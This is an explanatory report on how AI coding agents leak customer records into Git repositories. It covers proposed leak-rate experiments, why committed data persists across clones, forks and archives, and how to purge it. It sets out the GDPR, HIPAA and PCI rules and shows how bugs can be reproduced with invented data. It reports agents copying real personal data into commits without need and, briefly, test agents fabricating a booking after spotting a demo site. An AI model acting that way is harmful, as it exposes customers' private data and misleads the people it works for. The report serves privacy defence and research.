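2. Collect real bugs from the history of existing software, choose ones that depend on a customer's data, and write a support ticket for each. Record beforehand which fields cause the bug, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they set a minimum scope for each PrivacyPeek task.
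3. Give the agent what a developer might give it: the ticket, the repository, a database connection and permission to commit. Don't mention privacy.
4. Search every commit for the planted values, including commits that a later one reverses, and also search the commit messages, the pull request and any images. The search has to recognise altered values too, such as a date in another format or a surname in capitals.
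5. Record separately whether the agent fixed the bug and whether it ever retrieved the customer's record.

The last step prevents a mistake that Baek and colleagues encountered. One of their agents had to summarise GitLab issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only basic details such as the titles. The scoring model praised it for keeping the data safe, while a human reviewer objected that the agent had never seen the data. In the same way, a coding agent that never opens the customer table can't leak from it. The overall rate is the product of two others:

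share of runs with a leak = share of runs that retrieve the record × share of those runs that commit it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents retrieve the customer's record in 40% of runs and commit planted values in a quarter of those, for an overall rate of 10%. Knowing both the retrieval rate and the commit rate would help a company decide what to fix. If agents often retrieve records but rarely commit them, limiting database access would mainly reduce how much personal data the agents read. If they commit most of what they retrieve, the company also needs to check for personal data before each commit.

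The researchers should also count how much of each record the agent commits. In the invoice example, an agent that saved the whole row would commit 22 unneeded columns. An agent that removed only the columns the export code never reads would still commit seven of them, including the customer's street address. Both would commit the real surname, which should also count as a leak because the agent could have replaced it.

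Ten runs per task would be too few to estimate a leak rate precisely. If one of the ten runs leaked, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.3% to 45%. If none of 300 independent runs leaked, the researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Those runs would need to cover many different bugs, because repeated runs of one task mostly show how agents handle that task.

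The customers must also look real. In the Singapore and Korea tests, a few agents noticed that a flight-booking site was a demonstration and made up a reservation instead of booking one. An agent that realises the customers are fictional has good reason to copy their records into a fixture, so names like "Test User" would inflate the leak rate.

Once the basic experiment is set up, the researchers could test the explanations for why agents copy real records by changing one condition at a time. For example, they could add an instruction file that forbids fabricated data, or fill the fixtures folder with either real-looking or plainly fictional customers. Human developers should do a sample of the same tasks, with the same database and tickets, to show whether agents commit more personal data than people do.

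Even a precise result would apply only to tasks in which the agent can access customer data. To estimate how many real records agents commit across the industry, researchers would also need to know how many debugging tasks give agents that access, and companies rarely publish that number.

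## Where does a committed record go, and can it be removed?

Once a record is committed, it stays in the repository's history even if someone later deletes the file, and pushing the commit copies it to other machines. A company can usually remove the record from a private repository with a lot of work. If the repository was ever public, the company can't be sure of finding every copy.

### Why deleting the file isn't enough

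Git, the program most software projects use to keep their history, is at its core "a simple key-value data store", according to its documentation. A user stores content and receives a key that retrieves it later. The key is a hash, a string of 40 digits and letters that Git calculates from the content. In an example from *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter of an online Git guide, a file containing only the word "sweet" and a line break always gets a hash beginning with aa8237, whatever its name.

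Git stores the contents of each file in an object called a blob. A tree object lists the names in a folder and the blob for each name. A commit points to the previous commit and to one tree, which is a snapshot of the whole project. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that none of these objects ever changes.

In the invoice example, call the agent's commit A. A month later a colleague notices the fixture, deletes it in commit B and gives the test an invented surname. The tree of commit B doesn't list the fixture, so the file disappears from the project folder. But commit B points back to commit A, whose tree still lists it. Anyone with a copy of the repository can run this command, with the hash of the agent's commit in place of the letter A:

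`git show A:tests/fixtures/customer_48213.json`

Git then prints all 24 columns. Masking the values in the file would not have helped either, because Git saves the edited file as a new blob and keeps the old one.

Jeon (2026) reports removing identifying material from the latest version of a repository while writing *Silent Success*, but an earlier commit that Jeon had already pushed still contained it. A check for such material missed it because the check looked only at what was about to enter the repository.

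### Where the copies are

A push sends the commit to a host such as GitHub, and every developer who then clones the repository gets the full history. A fork creates another copy on the host, under a different account. GitHub keeps a reference to the commits in each pull request, so the fixture can remain available there after the developer deletes the branch.

Many companies use continuous integration, a service that runs tests after each push. When a test fails, the log often shows the values the test compared, which could include a customer's name and address. The service may also save test reports and other files, known as artifacts. Jeon's list of places to check after a removal also includes backups, mirrors, caches and search indexes.

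The agent's conversation holds a separate copy of the record, even if the agent never commits it. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents in 2025 and found that Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, resent the whole conversation with each request. An agent that works this way would send customer 48213's row to the model provider at least once for each of the five steps after the query.

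The default retention periods in the table come from GitHub's *Configuring the retention period*, Anthropic's *Data usage* and *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's *Your data*.

| Copy | Default retention |
|---|---|
| GitHub's continuous-integration logs and artifacts | 90 days |
| Claude Code transcript on the developer's computer, in plain text | 30 days |
| Claude Code transcript in Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to such records | 6 years |
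| Claude Code data on Anthropic's servers, commercial account | 30 days |
| Claude Code data on Anthropic's servers, personal account | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training |
| Claude Code transcript that a user sends to Anthropic with the feedback command | 5 years |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API | Up to 30 days for most features |
| Conversations stored through OpenAI's Conversations API | Until the customer deletes them |

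Customers can change some of these periods. GitHub allows 1 to 90 days for public repositories and 1 to 400 for private ones, but a new setting applies only to new logs and artifacts. A company that shortens the period after a leak must still delete the existing logs and artifacts or wait for them to expire.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers zero data retention, under which they generally don't store prompts and responses. But Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless the customer has a special arrangement. Its *Zero data retention* terms for Claude Code also allow it to keep a session for up to two years if the session is flagged for a policy violation.

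### Private and public repositories

People with access to a private repository, such as employees and contractors, can read the fixture, and so can the tools they connect. There may be hundreds of these people, but the company can list them and their tools. It can't list everyone who might read a public repository, because anyone can. *How bad can it git?* (2019), a study of leaked passwords and keys, points out that attackers can watch public commits in real time.

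Public archives also make copies. Software Heritage, an archive run by the French research institute Inria, collects public code and its history without screening them, according to the archive's *Content policy*. It keeps the code even if the owner deletes the repository. World of Code, a collection for researchers, never deletes a commit it has collected.

*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) compared the World of Code archive with a log of public pushes to GitHub. The archive contained 53.35% of the about 1.1 billion commits in the log. Another 6.47% were missing from the archive and had disappeared from their branches through a force-push, which overwrites the host's version of a branch. Some developers probably force-pushed before the archive's next collection, so quick removal can keep a record out of an archive, but a developer can't count on it.

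Public code can also become training data for AI models. GitHub built the first models for Copilot, its coding assistant, partly from publicly available data. Deleting a fixture from a repository doesn't remove it from datasets that already include it, or from models trained on those datasets.

GitHub doesn't train models on the stored contents of private repositories. But its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows it to train on what users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans send to the assistant and receive from it, which can include code from private repositories, unless they opt out. The policy exempts the Business and Enterprise plans and all enterprise-owned repositories, so the risk is probably greatest at small companies whose developers use personal plans.

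A private repository may not stay private. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes a company that makes a private fork for internal work and later publishes the original repository. Anyone can then use the public repository to read commits made in the fork before publication. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* confirms this behavior. Software faults are another, probably smaller, risk. GitHub once fixed a flaw that let attackers read cached previews of some files in private repositories.

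### A company can replace a leaked key but not a birth date

Most advice about leaks in repositories concerns passwords and keys, and it starts with replacing them. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says that replacing them may be enough, since the old ones no longer work. GitHub generally replaced leaked secrets in its own repositories and kept the repositories, because deleting the repositories would have destroyed evidence that investigators might need.

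Leaked keys also tend to become harmless with time. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched commits that developers had tried to erase from public repositories since 2020 and found thousands of working secrets. Fewer of the older secrets still worked, most likely because they had expired or their owners had revoked them.

Personal data doesn't expire in this way. Customer 48213 could get a new email address or bank account, but not a new date of birth. If the support notes mention a death in the family, that will remain true and private. The company can't change these facts for the customer, so it has to try to remove the record. Data protection law may also require it to erase the data or notify people.

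### Removing the record

The company should first restrict access to the repository and pause all work in it, including by agents. Otherwise new commits may build on the old history, and the company would have to discard those commits or repeat the cleanup. When a person loses access to a private repository, GitHub deletes that person's forks but can't delete clones on their computer.

A developer then rewrites the history in a fresh clone with git filter-repo, a tool that rebuilds the commits without the chosen file:

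`git filter-repo --sensitive-data-removal --invert-paths --path tests/fixtures/customer_48213.json`

Removing a file with `git filter-repo` requires the `--invert-paths` option. Without it, the tool keeps only the named file and removes everything else. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' guide to removing personal and health data from GitHub, *Sensitive info*, omits the option from its command.

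The command removes only files at the path it is given, so if someone has moved or renamed the fixture, the developer must add the other path. The customer's address may also be in a saved snapshot or a log file. A different option replaces chosen text throughout the history, but it skips binary files, such as screenshots. Rewriting history also changes the hash of the commit that added the file and of every later commit, which can break tools that depend on the old hashes.

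Next, the developer overwrites the copy on GitHub with `git push --force --mirror origin`. GitHub rejects the push's changes to pull request references, which are read-only. The old commits also remain on GitHub's servers, where anyone who can read the repository can open them by their hashes. Brizinov found one that was still readable ten years after a force-push had removed it from its branch.

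The hash offers little protection. Leon points out that GitHub accepts shortened hashes of as few as four characters, which leaves only 65,536 combinations to try. For public repositories, the independent project GH Archive also records the hashes of pushed commits.

Only the host can remove these remaining copies. GitHub's support team asks for the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the first commit that the rewrite changed. It then deletes the affected pull requests or their references to the data, clears cached pages and deletes the leftover objects from storage. The company can then no longer view the changes in those pull requests. GitHub helps only if replacing credentials would not solve the problem, which should be the case for a birth date.

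Atlassian's *How do I remove sensitive/unwanted content that was pushed to my Bitbucket* explains that its Bitbucket server also preserves objects from pull requests. Removing them requires manual database changes, which can do damage if made incorrectly.

Forks make removal harder because GitHub completes the purge only if no fork still refers to the data. The company has to persuade the owners of any such forks to cooperate, and GitHub can't provide their contact details. Even a deleted fork can leave data behind, since GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network. Leon's team checked three often-forked repositories from a large AI company and easily found 40 working keys in deleted forks. Leon describes such data as available "forever", which is a fair description of the default, although GitHub's support team can purge it in some cases.

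Colleagues need to delete their old clones or clean them carefully. If one of them runs an ordinary `git pull` and then `git push` from an old clone, the record returns to GitHub. Deleting a branch in an old clone does not immediately remove the record, because Git keeps the objects for a grace period. Coding agents can add to the number of clones, because some work on their own copy of the repository. Claude Code on the web, for example, clones it to a virtual machine.

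Jeon deleted the remote repository and recreated it from a single clean commit instead of rewriting the history. This is simpler but loses the earlier commits, and it may not work if anyone has forked the repository. Leon once told a large technology company that it had published a private key. The company deleted the repository immediately, but Leon could still read the commit through a fork.

Copies outside Git need separate requests. A person whose details are in someone else's repository can use GitHub's process for removing private information, which is generally meant for specific details, not whole files. Software Heritage accepts takedown requests, but its *Document takedown request processing workflow* calls deletion "a very involved process" because the archive keeps its data in several systems. Other organisations run mirrors of the archive and decide separately whether to delete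 their copies.

Finally, the developer should check that the record is gone. A new clone should contain neither the fixture nor the customer's email address anywhere in its history, but the host may still hold data that the clone doesn't include. When Brizinov made a new clone after a force-push, it looked clean, but GitHub still displayed the deleted commit. The developer should therefore note the hash of commit A before the rewrite and try to open that commit on GitHub afterwards.

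## Is it lawful to test software with real customer records?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, sometimes allows a company to copy real customer records to find and fix a bug, but rarely gives it a legal reason to keep them in a permanent test. The GDPR has no rule specifically for test data or coding agents. Courts and regulators have applied its general principles to software testing, though apparently not yet to a test written by an agent.

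### The Digi case

The closest precedent is the Court of Justice of the EU's 2022 judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*. Digi, one of Hungary's largest internet and television providers, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in April 2018. It corrected the fault but didn't delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on about 322,000 people and told Digi, sending one line of the database as proof. Digi fixed the weakness, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority two days after learning of it.

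The authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping the database for nearly 18 months without a purpose. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority also found that Digi's failure to delete it had directly allowed the breach. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret two of the GDPR's principles.

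The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Digi had collected its customers' data to sign and carry out subscription contracts. The court held that copying the data into a new database was "further processing", which is lawful if it is compatible with the original purpose. Whether it is compatible depends on five factors in particular:

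- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the customers
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the customers
- the safeguards, such as encryption

In Digi's case, the court saw a specific link between correcting errors in the subscriber database and providing the service that customers had paid for, because such errors could harm that service. Customers could also expect a provider to use their data to correct these errors. Purpose limitation therefore does not rule out a test copy of real data, although the court left the final assessment of Digi's copy to the Hungarian judges.

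A company must also comply with the separate principle of storage limitation, which forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. The court ruled that a company may not keep a test copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi argued that it had left the database in place by oversight, but the court considered this irrelevant to whether Digi had kept the data too long. A company must also be able to show that it still needs the data.

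### A test that never ends

The court did not consider regression tests, so applying its reasoning to the invoice example is an inference.

The agent's first look at customer 48213's data would probably pass the compatibility test at least as easily as Digi's copy, because the customer had complained about the invoice download and would expect the company to look at the relevant data to fix it. The support notes are harder to justify. The export code never reads them, and they might mention an illness, which would make them sensitive.

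The fixture becomes a bigger problem once the bug is fixed, because the agent then knows what causes the crash and could use an invented surname instead. A company could argue that it still needs the real data because a regression test runs after every change to the code, but this argument is probably weak.

The company has a better case for using the real row while nobody understands the bug, but it needs the row only for the investigation. It could keep the row outside the repository and set a date for deleting it.

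Digi's database covered hundreds of thousands of people, while the fixture covers one. That difference would matter for the size of a fine, but the storage rule applies even to one person's data. To comply, the company would have to remove the fixture from the repository's history as well as from the latest version.

### The Norwegian fine and regulators' advice

Digi's main failure was keeping the data too long. A regulator may also find that an organization should not have used real data at all, as happened to the Norwegian Confederation of Sport. (Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR.) *Norwegian DPA* (2021), a press release by the Norwegian regulator, describes the case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, republished the release.

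While the confederation was testing how to move a database from its own servers to the cloud, an error exposed the data of 3.2 million people on a public internet address for 87 days. The data included names, birth dates, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, and 486,447 of the people were children aged 3 to 17. The regulator knew of no unauthorised person who had exploited the exposure, but still fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner (€125,000). It had first announced a fine twice as large, and halved it after receiving new information about the confederation's finances.

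The decision partly concerned poor security and the lack of an adequate risk assessment before the tests. The regulator also found that the confederation had no legal basis for testing with these data, because synthetic data, or at least far fewer real records, would have been enough. This is stricter than *Digi*, which came more than a year later. Under *Digi*, a company that lawfully collected its data needs no separate legal basis for testing that is compatible with the original purpose.

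However, both decisions require the use of real data to be necessary. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that every legal basis in the GDPR except consent requires necessity, and that data minimisation adds a further necessity requirement. An agent that could easily invent a suitable customer would therefore have difficulty showing that it needed a real one, even for a short test.

The Norwegian regulator strongly recommends fictitious data for testing. The French regulator, CNIL, tells organisations in its data security guide to develop and test in an environment separate from production, with fictitious or anonymised data, and lists the use of real personal data among the practices to avoid. It asks for fictitious data "as far as possible", which leaves some room for using real data when a bug can't be reproduced any other way. The UK regulator's guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies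 is more general and suggests that organisations consider synthetic data when they don't need to share personal data.

This advice is not binding in the way the GDPR is, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to convince a regulator that it had no alternative.

### Other duties under the GDPR

A customer's record in a repository affects several other duties. Most apply to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the invoice example, the controller is the software company.

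| Duty | What the GDPR requires | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Use only the data necessary for the purpose | The test did not need 22 of the 24 columns, or the customer's real surname |
| Data protection by design and by default (Article 25) | Build the principles into systems, and use only necessary data by default | The company could have given the agent a database account that can't read the support notes or bank details |
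| Security (Article 32) | Protect data in proportion to the risk | Many people who can read the repository probably have no access to the customer table |
| Processors (Article 28) | Have a contract with any outside firm that handles data on the company's behalf | The model provider receives the row, and so does the code host if the company uses one |
| Breach notification (Articles 33 and 34) | Report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and tell the people affected if the risk is high | The company has to judge the risk from who could read the fixture and which columns it contains |
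| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs them | A search of the production database alone would miss the fixture |

The duty about processors can be harder to meet when developers use their own accounts. A company that buys a coding agent for its staff normally signs a data processing agreement with the provider. If a developer connects a personal account to the production database, customer records may go to a provider that has no such agreement with the company. If the provider also trains its models on the conversation, it uses the data for its own purposes and becomes a controller for that use.

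A committed customer record may count as a personal data breach, which the GDPR defines as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. A fixture in a public repository would almost certainly meet this definition. In a private repository, it depends on whether the people with access had permission to see customer data. If the only readers were a few employees bound by confidentiality, the company might reasonably decide not to notify the regulator because the customer was not at risk, but it would still have to document the breach internally. That decision would be harder to defend if outside contractors had been able to read the customer's bank account number for two years.

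### When masked data are still personal data

A company can avoid most of these duties if the fixture contains no personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to pseudonymised data, at least when the holder can link the data back to people. Masking can produce either kind, depending on what remains in the record and who holds it.

A masked record is still personal data for the company if the company can still match it to the customer. Suppose the agent replaces the customer's name, address and bank details but saves the file under its original name, customer_48213.json. Anyone with access to the production database can look up that number. Renaming the file may not help if the record keeps the exact time the customer opened the account, since probably only one row has that value.

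It is less clear whether the record is personal data for a contractor who can read the repository but not the production database. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed a similar question in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

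The judgment has three main parts. First, a person's opinions are closely linked to that person, so a regulator doesn't have to examine their content, purpose or effects to establish that they relate to their author. Second, pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation effectively prevents that recipient from identifying the people concerned. Third, the duty to inform people depends on the controller's point of view when it collects the data, so the SRB had to mention the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

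The Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's judgment against the EDPS and sent the case back. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also matters for private companies, because that regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

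Under the ruling, a well-masked record in the fixture could be personal data for the company but not for the contractor, so the company would still have to justify keeping it. The ruling also makes free text harder to mask. If the support notes quote the customer's complaint, they still express that person's opinion after the agent has removed the name.

The EDPB's guidelines on pseudonymisation are stricter in one respect. They treat data as personal if someone could use additional information to link the data to a person, even if somebody else holds that information. The EDPB adopted this draft in January 2025, before the ruling. It had planned to cover anonymisation in the same document (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). The text was still a consultation version when the EDPB published feedback from 115 participants in February 2026, according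 to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

The EDPB then published separate draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, updating a 2014 opinion. The draft takes the SRB ruling into account, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by the IDPC, Malta's regulator. Covington's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual or if the individual is neither identified nor identifiable. The consultation closed on 30 October.

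An invented customer record passes this test because it does not relate to anyone. A fixture that keeps only the real surname and the export format might fail, because Villavicencio-Ordóñez is a rare name, few customers use the fixed-width format, and the ticket number in a commit message could lead a colleague to the complaint. Removing 22 columns makes the fixture much less harmful but doesn't necessarily make it anonymous.

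### Possible changes to EU law

The legal distinction between personal and anonymous data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, one of which would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that under this change, data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

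The member states rejected that change. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it keeps the existing definition. An earlier Council compromise text had dropped the Commission's wording and proposed a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation. In June, a further draft (Council of the EU, 2026) added a paragraph about passing pseudonymised data on to others. The October position includes new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Depending on its final form, this wording could clarify what a company may share with a contractor or a model provider.

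The Commission has also proposed relaxing breach notification. A company would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so (LexBlog, 2025). Many breaches involving records in private repositories would probably fall below that threshold.

None of this was law in December 2026. The member states can't begin negotiations with the European Parliament until the Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that month that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. For now, companies should work with the existing definition and the 72-hour deadline.

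### Health records, payment cards and US government systems

Some rules outside the GDPR are more specific about test data or about what a company must remove from a record. In the United States, the privacy rule under the health law HIPAA applies to health insurers, most health-care providers and the firms that handle patient data for them. It doesn't prohibit testing with patient records outright, but it limits most uses to the minimum necessary. De-identified records are exempt, and there are two ways to de-identify them:

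- Expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification by an expected recipient is very small, and documents the analysis.
- Safe harbor. The organisation removes 18 types of identifier relating to patients and their relatives, employers and household members. They include names, email addresses, account numbers, IP addresses, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all parts of dates about a person except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

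If customer 48213 were a patient of an American clinic, even the two-column fixture would fail the safe harbor standard because it contains a real surname. The clinic could make the fixture compliant by replacing that surname with an invented one.

Payment cards have an industry standard, PCI DSS, which card companies and banks impose through contracts. Requirement 6.5.5 prohibits live card numbers in pre-production environments, such as those for development and testing, unless the environment is part of the company's protected card-data systems and meets all applicable security requirements. A server that runs an ordinary repository's tests would rarely qualify. The rule covers full card numbers, so the last four digits in the invoice fixture would not break it, but a recorded response from a payment provider might. Under requirement 6.5.6, companies must also remove test data and test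 accounts before a system goes into production.

US federal agencies follow a catalogue of security and privacy controls, NIST SP 800-53, which many private companies also use voluntarily. Control PM-25 requires an organisation to have policies on using personal information in internal testing, to minimise the amount used, and to authorise its use when a test requires it. Control SA-3(2) requires the organisation to approve, document and control the use of live data of any kind in pre-production environments, and to protect those environments at the same level as the data. An agent that copies a production row into a fixture on its own initiative would bypass the approval step.

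### Who answers for the agent's act?

Under the GDPR, only people and organisations can be controllers, so a coding agent can't be one. The regulation defines processing as operations on personal data "whether or not by automated means", which includes queries run and files written by software. The company that uses the agent on its customers' data is normally responsible as the controller, and it must be able to show that it followed the rules. An employee who uses the agent for the company's purposes does not usually become a separate controller.

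The model provider has its own duties as a processor, such as keeping the data secure and following the company's instructions. A contract may let the company recover some of its losses from the provider, but it doesn't remove the company's responsibility to the customer.

It is less certain when a regulator could fine the company for something no person decided to do. In its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It also held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if management did not know about them. The court was thinking of people, and it is unclear how the second rule would apply to an agent that acted without a specific instruction.

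A regulator may not need to settle that point, because it can look at how people set up the agent. If they gave it unrestricted access to production, switched off permission requests and told it never to use invented data, the company would struggle to show it had not been negligent. The company would have a better defence if it had limited the agent's access and checked each commit for personal data, although it would still have to remove the record.

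## Can a bug be reproduced without the customer's data?

Usually it can, because a bug depends on some property of the input and rarely on whose input it is. In the invoice example, the export crashes for any customer who uses the fixed-width format and whose surname has a multi-byte character that crosses the 20-byte limit. Customer 48213 was the only one who had complained. An agent can write the test with an invented customer who meets the same two conditions.

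To reproduce a bug without the customer's data, the agent has to find out which parts of the record trigger the bug, and then which properties of those parts matter. Automatic methods for both existed long before coding agents. Delta debugging removes the parts of an input that aren't needed to trigger the bug. Path conditions describe the properties that the remaining parts must have, so that a program can compute a different input that fails in the same way.

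### Removing the columns that don't matter

In July 1999 the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and it asked volunteers to shorten them by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with an algorithm called ddmin. It needs a failing input, a way to divide it into pieces, and an automatic test that recognises the failure.

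In a customer record, the natural pieces are the columns. To remove a column, the agent replaces the customer's value with a harmless default, such as "Test" for the surname and "spreadsheet" for the export format. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Split the columns into two groups of about equal size.
2. Test each group alone, with defaults everywhere else. If the crash still happens, keep only that group and go back to step 1.
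3. If no group crashes alone, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the crash still happens, discard the group that was left out and repeat from step 2 with the remaining groups.
4. If that doesn't work either, split the columns into twice as many groups, or into single columns if there are too few for that, and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when every group is a single column and removing any one of them makes the crash disappear.

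Suppose the surname is the 5th of the 24 columns and the export format is the 19th. The first half of the record contains the surname but not the format, and the second half contains the format but not the surname, so neither half crashes. None of the four quarters crashes alone either. The first crash comes in run 8, when ddmin leaves out the second quarter. These are the runs in which the crash persisted:

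| Test run | Columns that ddmin discards | Columns left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | email, phone, street_address, city, postcode, country | 18 |
| 9 | tax_id, iban, card_last4, plan, credit_limit, balance_due | 12 |
| 14 | customer_id, account_number, title | 9 |
| 16 | support_notes, created_at, last_login_ip | 6 |
| 21 | first_name | 5 |
| 23 | language, marketing_consent | 3 |
| 27 | date_of_birth | 2 |

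After run 27 only surname and export_format remain. The algorithm has already tried each of them alone, without a crash, so it stops.

Zeller and Hildebrandt call such a result 1-minimal, meaning that no single piece can be removed without losing the failure. A smaller failing input might still exist, but ruling that out in general would require testing every combination of columns, and 24 columns have about 16.8 million. In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n runs for n pieces, or 648 for this record. A simple loop that tries to drop one column at a time would have needed only 24 runs here, so ddmin has no advantage on a short record, but it does on long inputs. When Zeller and Hildebrandt crashed a plotting program with a million random characters, ddmin found the one character responsible in 24 tests. On a web page of 896 lines that crashed Mozilla, it needed 57 tests to find the line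 that triggered the crash.

The test has to check for the original failure, not just any failure. If the agent leaves the country blank by default and the export rejects blank countries, the agent will see an error unrelated to surnames. Zeller and Hildebrandt met this problem with NROFF, a text formatter. When any crash counted, ddmin cut one input from 1,000 characters to 2. It could cut the input only to 60 characters when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program, reached through the same function calls, so the two-character input had triggered a different bug. In the invoice example, the agent should therefore check that each run ends in the same text-decoding error at the same line.

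Delta debugging only removes data, so whatever remains is still the customer's. The agent could go on to remove letters from the surname, but it could drop only the final "ez". Removing any earlier letter moves the ñ away from the 20-byte limit, and the crash disappears. The shortest surname ddmin can produce is Villavicencio-Ordóñ, which identifies the customer as well as the full name does.

### Computing a value that belongs to nobody

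Symbolic execution can reproduce a crash without the original input. It follows the crashing run through the program but treats the input as a set of unknowns, for example b1 for the first byte of the surname and b2 for the second. Each time the program branches on the input, the tool records the requirement that the unknowns must meet for the program to take the same branch. Together these requirements form the path condition. If the program is deterministic, any input that satisfies the path condition takes the same route to the same point. A constraint solver, which searches for values that meet a set of requirements, can then supply a new input.

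The crashing export made three relevant choices:

- It used the fixed-width exporter, so export_format must be "fixed".
- It shortened the surname, so the surname must have at least 21 bytes.
- It could not decode the shortened surname, because the cut fell inside a character. In UTF-8, every byte of a character after the first has a value from 128 to 191, and no character starts with such a byte. The 21st byte must therefore be in that range.

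The whole condition is:

`export_format = "fixed" AND length >= 21 AND 128 <= b21 <= 191`

The customer's surname satisfies it because its 21st byte is the second byte of ñ, which has the value 177. The simplest invented solution is nineteen letters "a" followed by "é". The letters fill bytes 1 to 19, and é fills bytes 20 and 21 with the values 195 and 169. In Python:

`surname = "a" * 19 + "\u00e9"`

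The code \u00e9 stands for é as a single character. It is safer than typing the letter, because some software stores é as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The "e" would then be byte 20, the cut would come after it without splitting a character, and the faulty code would not crash.

The agent should run the export three times before it relies on the new value:

| Invented surname | Code | Result |
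|---|---|---|
| Nineteen "a" and "é" | Faulty | Text-decoding error at the surname line |
| Nineteen "a" and "e" | Faulty | No error |
| Nineteen "a" and "é" | Corrected | No error, and the surname becomes nineteen "a" |

The middle run confirms that the crash comes from the two-byte character and not, say, from the strange name. The regression test then needs this surname, the "fixed" setting and defaults for everything else.

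An agent can work out the condition for a bug this simple by reading the faulty line, without a solver, and it may not need the customer's row. Python's error message for this crash includes "can't decode byte 0xc3 in position 19: unexpected end of data". Python counts positions from zero, so this is the 20th byte. The message and the line of code that cuts at 20 are enough to construct the test.

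If nobody has kept the message, the agent can ask the database about the surname without reading it:

`SELECT octet_length(surname), export_format FROM customer WHERE customer_id = 48213`

In PostgreSQL, a common database program, this returns 23 and "fixed", which suggests the problem is in the code that shortens long names. Delta debugging can work similarly, with a script that loads the row, does the 27 runs and prints only the names of the two columns that matter, so the other values never enter the agent's conversation.

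### Bug reports without the user's data

Researchers first combined these ideas for reports from human users. A software company wants the document that crashed its program, but the document may be confidential. *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a system designed at Microsoft in which the user's own computer makes a substitute. The computer replays the failed run from a log of the input, derives the path condition from the processor's instructions, and uses a solver to compute a new input that satisfies it. The user sees an estimate of how much the report reveals before anything leaves the computer.

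If a fraction α of all possible inputs of the same length satisfies the path condition, the report reveals −log2(α) bits about the original input. That is one bit if half of them satisfy it, and the entire input if only the original does. Counting the inputs that satisfy the condition exactly would take too long for large inputs, so the system computes an upper limit.

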